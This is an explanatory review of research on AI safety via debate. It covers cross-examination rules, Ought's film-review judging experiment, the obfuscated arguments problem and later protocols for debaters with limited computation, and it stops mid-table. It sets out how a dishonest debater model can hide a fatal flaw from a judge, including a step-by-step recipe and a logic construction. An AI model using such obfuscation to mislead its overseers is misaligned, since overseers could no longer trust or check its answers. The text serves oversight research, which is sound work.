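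Without this rule, Alice can defend the opened branch with one meaning while the rest of her argument relies on another. The judge then learns nothing about the whole argument from finding no error in that branch, because the branches don't form a single argument. With the rule, the copy has to choose one meaning for every branch, and if Alice's conclusion is false, every meaning makes at least one branch false. By the reasoning from 2018, if an unopened branch were false on the agreed meaning, Bob would have opened it. Refereed computation achieves the same effect by making each party commit to a hash of its whole history. Here Alice doesn't need to write anything out, because her commitment consists of the answers her copies would give.

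Cross-examination commits Alice to one meaning, but Bob still has to find the branch that is false under that meaning. The new rules didn't solve the problem of arguments whose flaw he can't locate.

People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for copying that work with human debaters. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can take the debate back to the relevant round. The other debater commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a debater who expects to lose could keep going back.

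The second substitute, which the researchers hadn't tested, uses teams of two. Alice's partner waits outside the room. If Bob suspects Alice of changing her meaning, her partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner then sees both answers and guesses which came from the person who hadn't read the rest. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. A reader of the post pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team with less than an even chance of winning should call for this test even if it suspects nothing.

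### From PSPACE to NEXP

The 2018 game can't go beyond PSPACE because the judge reads everything that matters. A computer can find the winner by trying every continuation in turn, using only about as much memory as one transcript takes up. Cross-examination removes this limit, since most of what Alice has committed to never appears in the transcript.

Suppose Alice misreports the result of a computation with 2^n steps, and each state of the machine is too large for the judge to read. She describes the midpoint state vaguely. In the first round, Bob can still decide which half to open. One midpoint follows from the true starting state and another leads to Alice's false result, so he asks her about a bit on which they differ. In the next round, the descriptions of the states at both ends of the remaining stretch may also be vague. A huge number of midpoints could then fit one end or the other,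 with none fitting both, and Bob could not find the error with any practical number of questions.

With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the game for any bit of any state. This copy doesn't know which part of the computation the debate will reach, so its answers together define a record of the entire computation, which nobody has to write down. Because the record ends in a false result, it must break the machine's rules at some step. Bob is a copy of the same model and supposedly knows what Alice would answer, so he can find that step and steer the debate to it.

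At the end, only a few bits are in dispute, and the judge can read them. If Alice stands by her record, she is defending a step that breaks the rules. If she changes a bit, Bob asks the early copy about it several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

On this basis, Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, though the proof may be exponentially long. For a question of 100 symbols, such a proof could have 2^100 lines, or about 10^30. Their proof of this claim is in a separate document, which one reader of the post found hard to parse. Like the 2018 theorem, the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Bob needs a great deal to search a record of that length.

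The assumption that Bob knows what Alice would answer may also be wrong. Another reader objected that two copies of a model with separate tasks would each think about their own task. One respondent suggested that both debaters could share the model's internal computations, but acknowledged that such details were uncertain. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, because a dishonest debater does best when its answers match those of its other copies but its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict them. They warned that training on such a game might be unstable.

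The researchers were unsure what judges should conclude from objections that nobody disputes. If an honest debater expects to win 90% of the time after conceding a false objection, but only 80% after challenging it, she will concede it and the false objection will stand. An unopened branch can therefore contain an error that both debaters know about.

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples, but they give no success rate for the new rules. The trials therefore provide much more evidence about how liars escape a check of one branch than about how often these rules stop them.

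### When the judge sees only one step

Opening the right branch helps only if the judge recognises the error in it. Ought's experiment with film reviews, published in January 2020, tested this ability more strictly than debate does, because each judge saw a single step of the argument, whereas a debate judge can usually look back at earlier rounds for context.

An expert who had read a whole review wrote a claim about it and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotes. The claim's chance of being true had to be 90% or more, or else 10% or less. A second expert added quotes that undermined each step. The judges rated how likely each step was to hold, and one bad step was enough to reject the claim.

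Ought compared three versions, each with the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping false ones below a fifth of everything accepted:

| What the judges evaluated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Sub-claims with quotes, then the claim with sub-claims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

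Evidence clearly helped, since judges who saw only the claim were guessing. The extra level of sub-claims made no clear difference, although some judges in that condition had more text to work with.

The low number of false claims accepted in the last row depended on a very strict setting. In effect, a step failed if the most sceptical of its judges, who numbered seven or eight on average, gave it less than a 23% chance. With a more ordinary setting, which rejected a step when the lower quarter of its ratings fell to 50% or less, the procedure accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and the average rating was above 50% for most steps, including those with false claims. A spot check that asks one person about one step can't use the most sceptical of several ratings.

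In eight of the nine cases where a false claim got through, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. Quotes could also mislead out of context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which suggests teenagers, but Ebert meant immature adults, and one of them had graduated from college. The evidence against the claim was scattered across the review, and the second expert couldn't fit it into a 200-character quote.

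The format was partly to blame, because the second expert could only quote and could not explain what was wrong. The OpenAI rules let a debater explain the flaw, and Ought proposed a similar change for its next experiment. Ought employees had written the claims and trees knowing the purpose of the study, and some judges saw several steps of the same tree, so the exact error rates may not carry over to other settings.

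Some true claims failed because the evidence was hard to split into parts. In one film review, a paragraph described the small humiliations in a woman's daily life. The paragraph as a whole conveyed a good opinion of the film, but no single sentence did. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases.

### Whether honest play needs a tree

If nobody can build a tree for a true claim, an honest debater may have no way to win with it. Demski and Shah discussed how much debate depends on such trees in the comments on Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020). Shah distinguished a strong assumption, that a person can break down any question and combine the answers correctly without help, from a weak one, that a suitable tree exists. Iterated amplification needs the strong assumption because a person does the splitting. Debate needs only the weak one, though the debaters must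 be able to find the tree. In a suitable tree, a person can verify every leaf, and every step above it given the answers below, and never accepts a wrong answer on the basis of correct sub-answers.

Shah argued that, given these assumptions, an honest player who moves first always wins a debate without a length limit. The first player, Alice, states the answer and the sub-answers from the tree. Bob has to dispute one of them, which takes the debate one level closer to a leaf, and at the leaf the judge sides with Alice. She can't do better than always winning, so she has no reason to lie. With a length limit, the argument would work only if every question had a tree shallow enough to fit, which Shah doubted.

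Shah also pointed to a formal treatment that derives the condition for an idealised game. In this game, only Alice makes statements. Each of her explanations includes the claim that its other parts imply the conclusion, so Bob can attack the inference as well. He points to one statement, and Alice either explains it further or stops and lets the judge try to verify it. Let d(s) be the difficulty of verifying statement s, scaled so that the judge can manage anything up to 1. If Alice is honest, Bob's best hope is to lead the judge to the hardest statement in her tree T, so Alice chooses the tree whose hardest final statement is easiest. She can win if

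min over T of (max over paths p in T of d(p)) ≤ 1,

where d(p) is the difficulty of the statement at the end of path p.

This condition holds exactly when Alice can build up the answer from statements the judge can verify. D₀ is the set of those statements. D₁ adds everything she can explain entirely with statements from D₀, D₂ adds everything she can explain entirely with statements from D₁, and so on. A statement in D₂ has an explanation whose parts each have a tree of depth at most 1, and joining these trees produces a tree of depth at most 2. The same reasoning shows that a statement is in Dₙ exactly when it has a tree of depth at most n.

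The result guarantees that an honest Alice can win, but it doesn't rule out a dishonest Alice winning too. It also assumes that both players are as capable as possible. A weaker Bob may miss the statement the judge can't verify, and Alice would then win with claims that should lose.

Demski wanted to defend debate without relying on trees. He assumed that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of its flaws that convinces the judge, and that bad defeaters have defeaters of their own. The judge scores each turn separately. A player gets one point for apparently defeating the previous statement, and the player whose statement was defeated loses two. Demski hoped this would lead a liar to give up early, whereas in a game with one winner and one loser, the losing side has every reason to keep arguing and hope for the last word.

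Shah replied that if honest arguments can have convincing defeaters too, nothing in the game distinguishes honesty from dishonesty. The larger penalty could even protect a liar, since Bob might withhold a correct objection for fear that Alice would defeat it with another lie. Demski conceded that his scoring helped only under rather strange assumptions. He still thought convincing lies might be harder to find than honest replies, but he recognised that this argument was about training, no longer about perfect play. Spelling it out made him somewhat less confident in debate.

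Shah also had to give up his claim that Demski's assumption implies the weak assumption about trees. Demski asked him to suppose that Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates. "Fish" would then be the correct answer to a question about Plato's lunch, but no argument or tree could establish it. Shah explained that by a correct answer he had meant one that players can defend with arguments that have no defeaters, and he accepted that this had little to do with factored cognition.

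Demski also doubted that Bob would engage with Alice's tree at all. If Alice breaks down the claim that 2 + 2 = 4 into simple steps, Bob can reply that the answer must be 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 5 is one less. When she asks which of her steps is wrong, he can say he doesn't know and challenge her to find the mistake in his argument. If the debate follows his argument instead of hers, he can keep supporting each false sum with another and never reach a leaf. Shah suggested examining both trees in parallel, which would take twice as much work.

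Barnes replied in the discussion that under her team's rules, an answer whose tree is short enough for the debate beats one whose tree never ends. She added that cross-examination could make even the depth limit unnecessary, because each debater would commit to a whole tree and the other would point to its weakest node. For very large trees, this works only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

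## 2020: arguments whose flaw no one can locate

Letting Bob choose which branch to check works only if he knows where Alice's error is. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that in the physics trials, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play can take more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano then found that a liar could often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language, and that the dishonest play was hard to tell from honest play.

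### Knowing that an argument is wrong

Barnes and colleagues had already run into such a case during the 2019 trials, when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was sure that without friction both pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing water has lower pressure. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the wrong step.

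She could have replied with the perpetual motion machine, which is simple and convincing. The judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, when debate is supposed to leave the judge only one small claim to settle.

The same write-up gives a counting example in which Bob has to guess. In the 2018 game about primes, he could follow Alice's error down to the number 91 because he knew the correct count for every part of the range. Suppose instead that the range consists of 1,024 blocks. Both debaters know the correct total and can count a single block exactly, but they can only estimate anything in between. Alice claims a total that is 8 too high and spreads the excess evenly, about 4 in each half. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so he picks one at random. After three halvings, the remaining part is about 1 too high, and after ten the excess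 averages 1/128. Alice's count for the final block is then almost certainly correct. In general, Bob will probably find nothing if the number of halvings is much larger than log₂ of the number of errors.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for constructing such arguments. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend, which may or may not be true. She looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer if she is allowed to assume it. She then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer, using the same recipe to defend each point.

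If Alice's answer is wrong, either the sub-claim or the implication must also be wrong, but neither debater knows which. If the sub-claim is true, Alice can defend it honestly. If it is false, she can still assume it when she defends the implication, and a false assumption makes a false conclusion much easier to reach. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has many false assumptions to use.

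A version in formal logic makes this exact. The expression A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend. She picks some A that is 50% likely to be true and makes two claims, (1) A and (2) A ⇒ F. Together they establish F. Since F is false, claim (2) is false if A is true, and claim (1) is false if A isn't, so exactly one of them is wrong. To support them, she picks B and C, which are also 50% likely:

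| Claim | First sub-claim | Second sub-claim |
|---|---|---|
| (1) A | (1.1) B ⇒ A | (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| (2) A ⇒ F | (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Suppose A is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are both true, because each ends in A. A ⇒ F is false, so (2.1) is false if C is true. If C is false, (2.1) is true, and (2.2) is false because it leads from a true statement to a false one.

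Now suppose A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are (2.1) and (2.2), because both end in it. If B is true, (1.1) is false. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) leads from a true statement to a false one.

| A | B or C | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | (2.1) |
| true | C is false | (2.2) |
| false | B is true | (1.1) |
| false | B is false | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four leaves has a 1 in 4 chance of being the false one. Alice can continue in the same way, supporting any claim Y with P ⇒ Y and (P ⇒ Y) ⇒ Y, where P is another claim that is 50% likely. If Y is true, both supporting claims are true, and if Y is false, exactly one of them is false. Each new level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false. At depth d, the chance that a particular leaf is false is 1 in 2^d, which is 1 in 1,024 at depth 10 and 1 in 1,048,576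 at depth 20. The formulas get longer with each level, so they wouldn't make good leaves for a human judge, and the example only shows how hard a single error can be to find.

Bob may not be able to express what he knows. If he gives (1) and (2) a 50% chance each, his answers seem to imply a 25% chance that both are true, although he knows they can't be. Barnes and Christiano therefore let debaters give conditional answers. Bob can then correctly say that (1) has a 50% chance of being true and that (2) has no chance if (1) is true, but the judge still doesn't know which claim to open.

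### The factors of RSA-2048

The best-known illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes nobody has found. Bob correctly says that the number has smaller prime factors. He supports this with a primality test, which can detect that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and a proof that the test is reliable. Alice says there are no such factors. She picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it.

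She chooses X so that both claims seem equally likely to be wrong. Bob knows that at least one is false, but not which one. If he could always tell, he could factor RSA-2048, because each correct choice would halve the range that contains a factor, and about a thousand choices would be enough to find it. Alice can also make Bob's reply about his own proof, saying that it must contain a mistake but she can't tell where.

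*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes a version in which Alice divides the range into many intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, so with a million intervals, a random check has at most a two-in-a-million chance of finding an error. Bob has no better method than checking every interval.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause a problem in practice, because the two arguments look so different. Bob might convince the judge that finding a mistake in his proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would be good evidence that his proof is sound, while his failure to find a factor would be almost no evidence for her claims. Barnes also told Filan that the proof wouldn't be very long, and one reader of the 2020 post asked why the judge couldn't verify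 all of it. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on a problem known to be intractable. But a long, unsuccessful search for a mistake isn't always good evidence that a proof is sound, since mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

### The physics trees

Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to dismiss. As far as they could tell, one could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one, Alice supports the false answer "It speeds up" by answering "yes" to two sub-questions, and she supports those answers with further ones. At every early branch, it is unclear which half of the tree contains the mistake. They saw no easy way to find it except to look at every node.

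A reader noticed that in the example with the ball, the honest debater spread his doubt evenly over the parts of the argument. Someone who knew only that the answer was wrong would have given the same probabilities.

For comparison, the researchers drew parts of two honest trees. One already had around 30 nodes when it was less than half complete. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect that much confidence.

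Such small differences matter because they compound. If an argument depends on 30 independent leaves and each is 96% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 29%. At 99% per leaf, it is about 74%. A judge who can't tell 96% from 99% therefore can't tell whether the argument is likely to hold.

The second honest tree, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had decided one particular node, because he hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support it. He would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. So an honest debater can lose at a single node even though his answer is correct.

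### Why the judge can't tell the difference

The judge sees much the same debate whether a long argument is honest or obfuscated. One side says a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the other says it is too likely. Every step the judge opens is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is obfuscated. Suppose a tree has 1,048,576 leaves, as in the logic example at depth 20, and the judge thinks it equally likely that none of them is false or that exactly one is. After opening 100 random leaves and finding no error, the judge should be 50.002% confident that the tree is sound.

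Putting the burden of proof on either debater doesn't solve this. Irving and colleagues made a single flaw enough to defeat an argument, whereas competitive debaters lose points for leaving any opposing argument unanswered. Bob therefore has to find the right point to attack. If the judge accepts any argument in which Bob can't show a flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated one. If the judge instead accepts Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long, sound argument.

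Barnes and Christiano considered whether obfuscated arguments can be recognised by their form. Obfuscated arguments don't reflect how Alice arrived at her belief, but honest arguments often don't either. An expert may have reached her answer through intuitive shortcuts, and in a debate she must either justify them or spell out the full argument. Honest arguments can also be long, complicated and conjunctive, as obfuscated ones are.

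An honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that her opponent would have found any flaw in her argument. This fails if that claim is false or if she doesn't know whether it's true. It also fails if she knows it's true only from experience she can't put into words, such as an intuition from many similar cases.

### Small or robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if random descent would have found any flaw in it. If Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, his choice of branch is no better than a random one. Barnes told Filan that a second model picking branches at random could then replace Bob. She considered this fairly obvious for conjunctive arguments, but was less sure what the simple equivalent would be for arguments where one good reason out of several is enough.

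Random descent can find a flaw if the argument is small enough for the overseer to come across a single false leaf, or if the argument is robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless many leaves are false. If the conclusion can be wrong only when at least a tenth of the leaves are false, about 30 random descents will very probably expose a wrong conclusion, however large the tree. Work in 2026 replaced this rough idea of robustness with an exact measure.

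This conclusion removes much of the expected benefit of debate. If the overseer can check enough steps to find a single flaw, both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check every step. Debate might still help with arguments that are too large for an unaided person to check but small relative to the computation used in training. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough.

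They saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without verifying it in each case.

### From NEXP to MA

The 2018 theorem for PSPACE and its extension to NEXP through cross-examination both assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if debaters are limited to fast algorithms, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

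The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who can be arbitrarily clever, supplies a proof, and Arthur checks it with a fast algorithm that can use random numbers. Arthur's time is limited, so the proof's length can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If that power were the cube, a proof for a question of 100 symbols could have at most a million lines, far fewer than the 10^30 possible in NEXP. Debate can then establish only what the debaters could have written out in full and checked.

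The researchers had always expected debaters to have limited computing power. They had hoped that models would develop concepts for quickly solving problems that would take exponentially many steps in human terms. In a debate, the models would translate only the disputed part into steps a person can follow. But Alice can choose an argument whose structure has little to do with those concepts, so they don't help Bob find the flaw.

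Human experts have a similar difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident on many questions, but that for far fewer of them the experts could write an argument that a layperson can verify step by step in a reasonable time. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In a debate, the model could defend the rule by reporting how well it did on each half of the training data and inviting its opponent to challenge one of the halves. But neither debater would remember the data in enough detail to continue, so even a justified belief can lead to a search that nobody can carry out.

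The limit is less certain than the earlier theorem. Barnes said in the 2021 interview that the formal proofs relating debate to Merlin and Arthur turned out to be difficult and that the team still wasn't sure it had got everything right.

### What readers proposed

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would always work. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may feel that an approach will get messy, but she can't easily turn that feeling into an argument. Barnes told Filan that she might find an argument about mechanics suspicious if it used forces where energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looks like. An obfuscated argument only has to look normal to the judge, even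 if every expert would find it suspicious. Barnes hoped that a separate method, imitative generalisation, would make knowledge learned from data easier to check.

Another proposal was for both debaters to write out a detailed argument, in language the judge understands, before the debate begins. Each would read the other's text and could quote short passages from it. The honest debater could then point to a contradiction or an unsupported statement, and the dishonest one would have to produce the supporting sentences. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But the time it takes grows with the length of the argument, so it helps only when the debaters can write the whole argument down, which limits it to problems in MA.

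A reader also asked how the problem affects iterated amplification, which has no opponent who could fail to find a flaw. Barnes answered that the equivalent is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Without unpacking the entire tree, an overseer can't always tell a good decomposition from a bad one that leads to a wrong answer.

She told Filan that amplification has basically the same limitations as debate. If a dishonest strategy wins in debate, she expected amplification to have a corresponding problem. She and Christiano mostly expected real training to look more like amplification, but they studied debate because it was easier to try with people. A debate needs two debaters and a judge, whereas testing a 30-node tree in which nobody sees the full context would take 30 people.

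### How often it happens

The reader who proposed a debate about obfuscation also found the result surprising and wondered whether it was unique to physics. The logic example doesn't depend on physics, but the evidence from realistic arguments does. When asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published trees, Barnes said the team hadn't tested this systematically and that she would like someone to. She told Filan that the researchers had come up with several such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing enough to move on to other work. She didn't think they had established the result in a way that should necessarily persuade others.

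An experiment in which people failed to build obfuscated arguments might not settle the matter either. Barnes pointed out that people don't usually think this way, but models trained to win debates could become very good at it.

In 2024, a reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argued that obfuscated arguments may be possible only in particular circumstances, which researchers could learn to recognise. Alice has to spread the probability of an error over many leaves, which is easy with factors but may often be hard. In many areas, a lie may soon lead to a contradiction. The reader suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see whether anything prevents it.

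The reply was that weak forms of the problem are common. If someone asks Alice for the best of something, she can give the best answer she has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he gets more computing time, so the overseer can test whether the result depends on which debater has more. Factoring is different because there is nothing between knowing no factor and having found one, so a little extra time doesn't help. Researchers would have to show that such wide gaps always come with extra structure that a protocol can use.

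The problem was still open in 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes ways to avoid it as an area of active research. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists it as the main way debate could fail to give the same result as examining the whole tree. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* partly addresses it with a protocol in which an honest debater can win using about as much computation as the opponent, provided the argument meets certain stability assumptions.

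## 2023 to 2025: protocols for debaters with limited computation

An obfuscated argument works because finding its flaw takes more computation than the honest debater has. The theorems of 2018 and 2020 don't capture this problem because they apply to debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set a stricter standard. The honest debater must be able to win with little more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the judge must need far less work than the honest debater.

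### Human judgement as a black box

Their example is a language model that drafts contracts. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. Only people can judge whether a passage means what the parties intended, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the experts as an oracle, a box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step and whose workings nobody can see. A program may consult the oracle as it runs. For example, a plan for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning might exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw, which requires a question to the oracle for each study. The debaters can consult the oracle too, but their questions represent predictions of what a person would say, based on what the debaters learned in training,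 so only the judge's questions take human time.

Two competing provers can still help the judge when a computation can consult a black box, but the older methods for checking proofs do not work. The PCP theorem and the 1990 result on questioning a single prover both rewrite a computation as algebra, and nobody can rewrite a step whose inner workings are hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these theorems become false in this setting.

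### The middle state

Suppose a program that occasionally queries the oracle takes about a million steps, and Alice claims that it outputs "yes". The debaters use the halving search from the 2018 proposal. In each round, Alice states what the memory contains at the midpoint and Bob names the faulty half. After 20 rounds, the judge checks a single step with at most one question to a person.

The new part of the proof is a count of the debaters' work. An honest Alice runs the program once and reads off each midpoint. An honest Bob runs both halves from the states Alice gave and compares the results. This takes Bob a million steps in the first round, half a million in the second, and about two million in total. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from extra computing power, because no midpoint can make both halves correct if the final result is false.

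The judge still has to read 20 descriptions of the whole memory. A second protocol avoids this with a step challenge. Alice writes out the entire record of the computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge reads only the entries that step depends on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this debate with cross-examination because, under their definition, the judge can look up parts of a record without reading the rest.

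| | Middle state | Step challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice | runs the program once | runs the program once |
| Honest Bob | does the work of about two runs | runs the program once |
| The judge reads | 20 full memory states | the entries behind one step |
| Questions to a person | at most one | at most one |

The number of human judgements is the same whether the program has a million steps or a billion. The protocols also work when Alice has to find the solution herself. She writes a plan and a full argument for it, and the program being debated is then one that checks every step of the argument. The guarantee covers only the work of defending or attacking the plan, not finding it. People answer the judge's questions during training. In deployment, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

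### When people disagree

Real judges give different answers to the same question, so in the theory the oracle answers "yes" with a certain probability, which Alice has to state. In the caffeine review, she might say that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob thinks this is wrong, he stops the debate, and the judge puts the question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

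If Bob accepts the figure of 0.75, the review still can't continue without a definite answer, which has to be drawn at random. The 2018 paper had left open how to stop a debater from rigging such draws. To prevent this, a copy of each debater names a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole part. For example, 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. If either copy picks its number at random, the result is random whatever the other copy does.

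Small errors can still add up. Suppose a program outputs "yes" only if 10,000 judgements are all "yes", and each judgement has a 100% probability of being "yes". If Alice lowers each probability by a hundredth of a percentage point, no realistic survey of raters would detect the change at any one step. But the chance that all 10,000 judgements are "yes" falls to about 37%.

The theorem therefore applies only to programs whose output is not too sensitive to such changes. They must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, meaning that for some number K, changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kδ. The program with 10,000 judgements meets this condition only for a K in the thousands. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the program, so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the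 number of steps, which is 1,000 for a program with a million steps.

The number of judgements is constant but can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The honest debater then wins with a probability of at least 60%, which repeated debates can increase. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a version of this theorem with somewhat different constants.

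### What the guarantee costs

Obfuscated arguments can't defeat this protocol because Bob carries out the whole computation himself and compares it with Alice's, so he never has to guess where the flaw is. Every step is a question that a person could judge and whose answer the debaters can predict, and there are few enough steps for Bob to go through them all. In the RSA-2048 example, Alice could win by claiming that no prime factor lies in any of a million intervals. Under this protocol, she would also have to supply the steps that establish each claim, and there are far too many possible factors for anyone to go through.

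Debate was originally appealing because nobody would have to write the full argument down, but an honest debater must still be able to carry out the full human-checkable computation. In a decomposition tree, this means going through all q^d leaves. With q = 5 and d = 6, there are 15,625 leaves. With q = 10 and d = 12, there are a trillion, and the debaters have to work through all of them even though the judge looks at only one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares this to a programmer having to document every piece of code so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any objection a reviewer might raise.

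The results also depend on the strong assumption that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately on every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may attribute too much power to the debaters. They leave open whether the results hold when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

### Short for the AI, too long for people

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* argues that an AI system is unlikely to do anything that has, in the strictest sense, no human-checkable form. According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the original number. Human judgement and the AI's processing are both computations, so it should be possible to translate one into steps of the other with at most a polynomial slowdown.

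The human-checkable version can still take too many steps to be practical. If it takes the cube of the number of steps the AI takes, a million AI steps become 10^18 human steps. The post gives the example of a model that has learned a rule from its training data. Applying the rule takes little time, but a justification that a person could check might be as long as the data.

To study such cases, the post adds a second oracle for the AI's own heuristics. This oracle can also answer "I don't know", and any question it can answer breaks down into a larger number of steps that a person could judge. If an AI computation has 1,000 steps and each breaks down into 1,000 human-checkable ones, a full record would have a million steps. In a two-level debate, Alice writes out only the 1,000 AI steps, Bob picks one, and Alice breaks that one down, for a total of 2,000 steps.

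The shortcut fails if Alice fills her 1,000 steps with questions that the second oracle answers with "I don't know". She can then get exactly one answer wrong without either debater knowing which one. Bob has to unpack all 1,000 steps to find it, which brings the total back to a million.

One idea was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer this kind of question. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes he has chosen, so that he knows the answer, and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors of the product lie. If the copy can't find them, Alice has no basis for claiming to know where the factors of the original number lie.

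This works only if Bob can construct questions that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones, and sometimes he can't. The post's counterexample uses a hash whose value nobody can predict without computing it. If the task is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can choose an input first and compute the output from it. But if the output has to meet a fixed condition, as in the puzzles that secure some cryptocurrencies, he can't do this and has to search for an input like everyone else.

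A reader asked why the copy couldn't answer "I don't know". The researchers replied that this would count against Alice only if the test question were provably about as hard as the original one, and they had no useful way to define that. They added that they had a different protocol with better properties, which they would publish soon.

### Estimating instead of searching

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol of that name, along with a paper the two had written with Piliouras. Alice is now the prover, who breaks the claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each sub-claim is to be true and never has to say which one is false. Alice then picks the sub-claim to open, a choice Bob made in earlier versions of debate.

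Before the first round, Bob also estimates the probability of the main claim. A round then proceeds as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She offers sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability of each.
3. The protocol works out what these new estimates imply for the current claim. If they differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she earns points in proportion to the gap. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
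4. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim of the next round.

At the bottom of the tree, the human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the implied estimate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger the more closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

For example, suppose Alice truthfully claims that caffeine improves learning and supports this with three studies that each found an improvement. Two of the three are enough to establish the claim. Bob wants to deny the claim and gives it a probability of only 20%. Alice says this is too low.

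Bob can remain consistent by giving each study a 30% probability. If he treats the studies as independent, the chance that at least two hold is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. That is close to 20%, so Alice earns almost nothing in this round. She then opens one study and says that 30% is too low, and the judge confirms that the study found an improvement. Bob could avoid this by giving each study 100%, but then his figures would imply 100% for a claim that he put at 20%.

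In this example, the three payments have weights of 4/9, 2/3 and 1, so each counts one and a half times as much as the one before:

| Bob's estimates | At the start | For inconsistency | From the judge's verdict | Alice's total |
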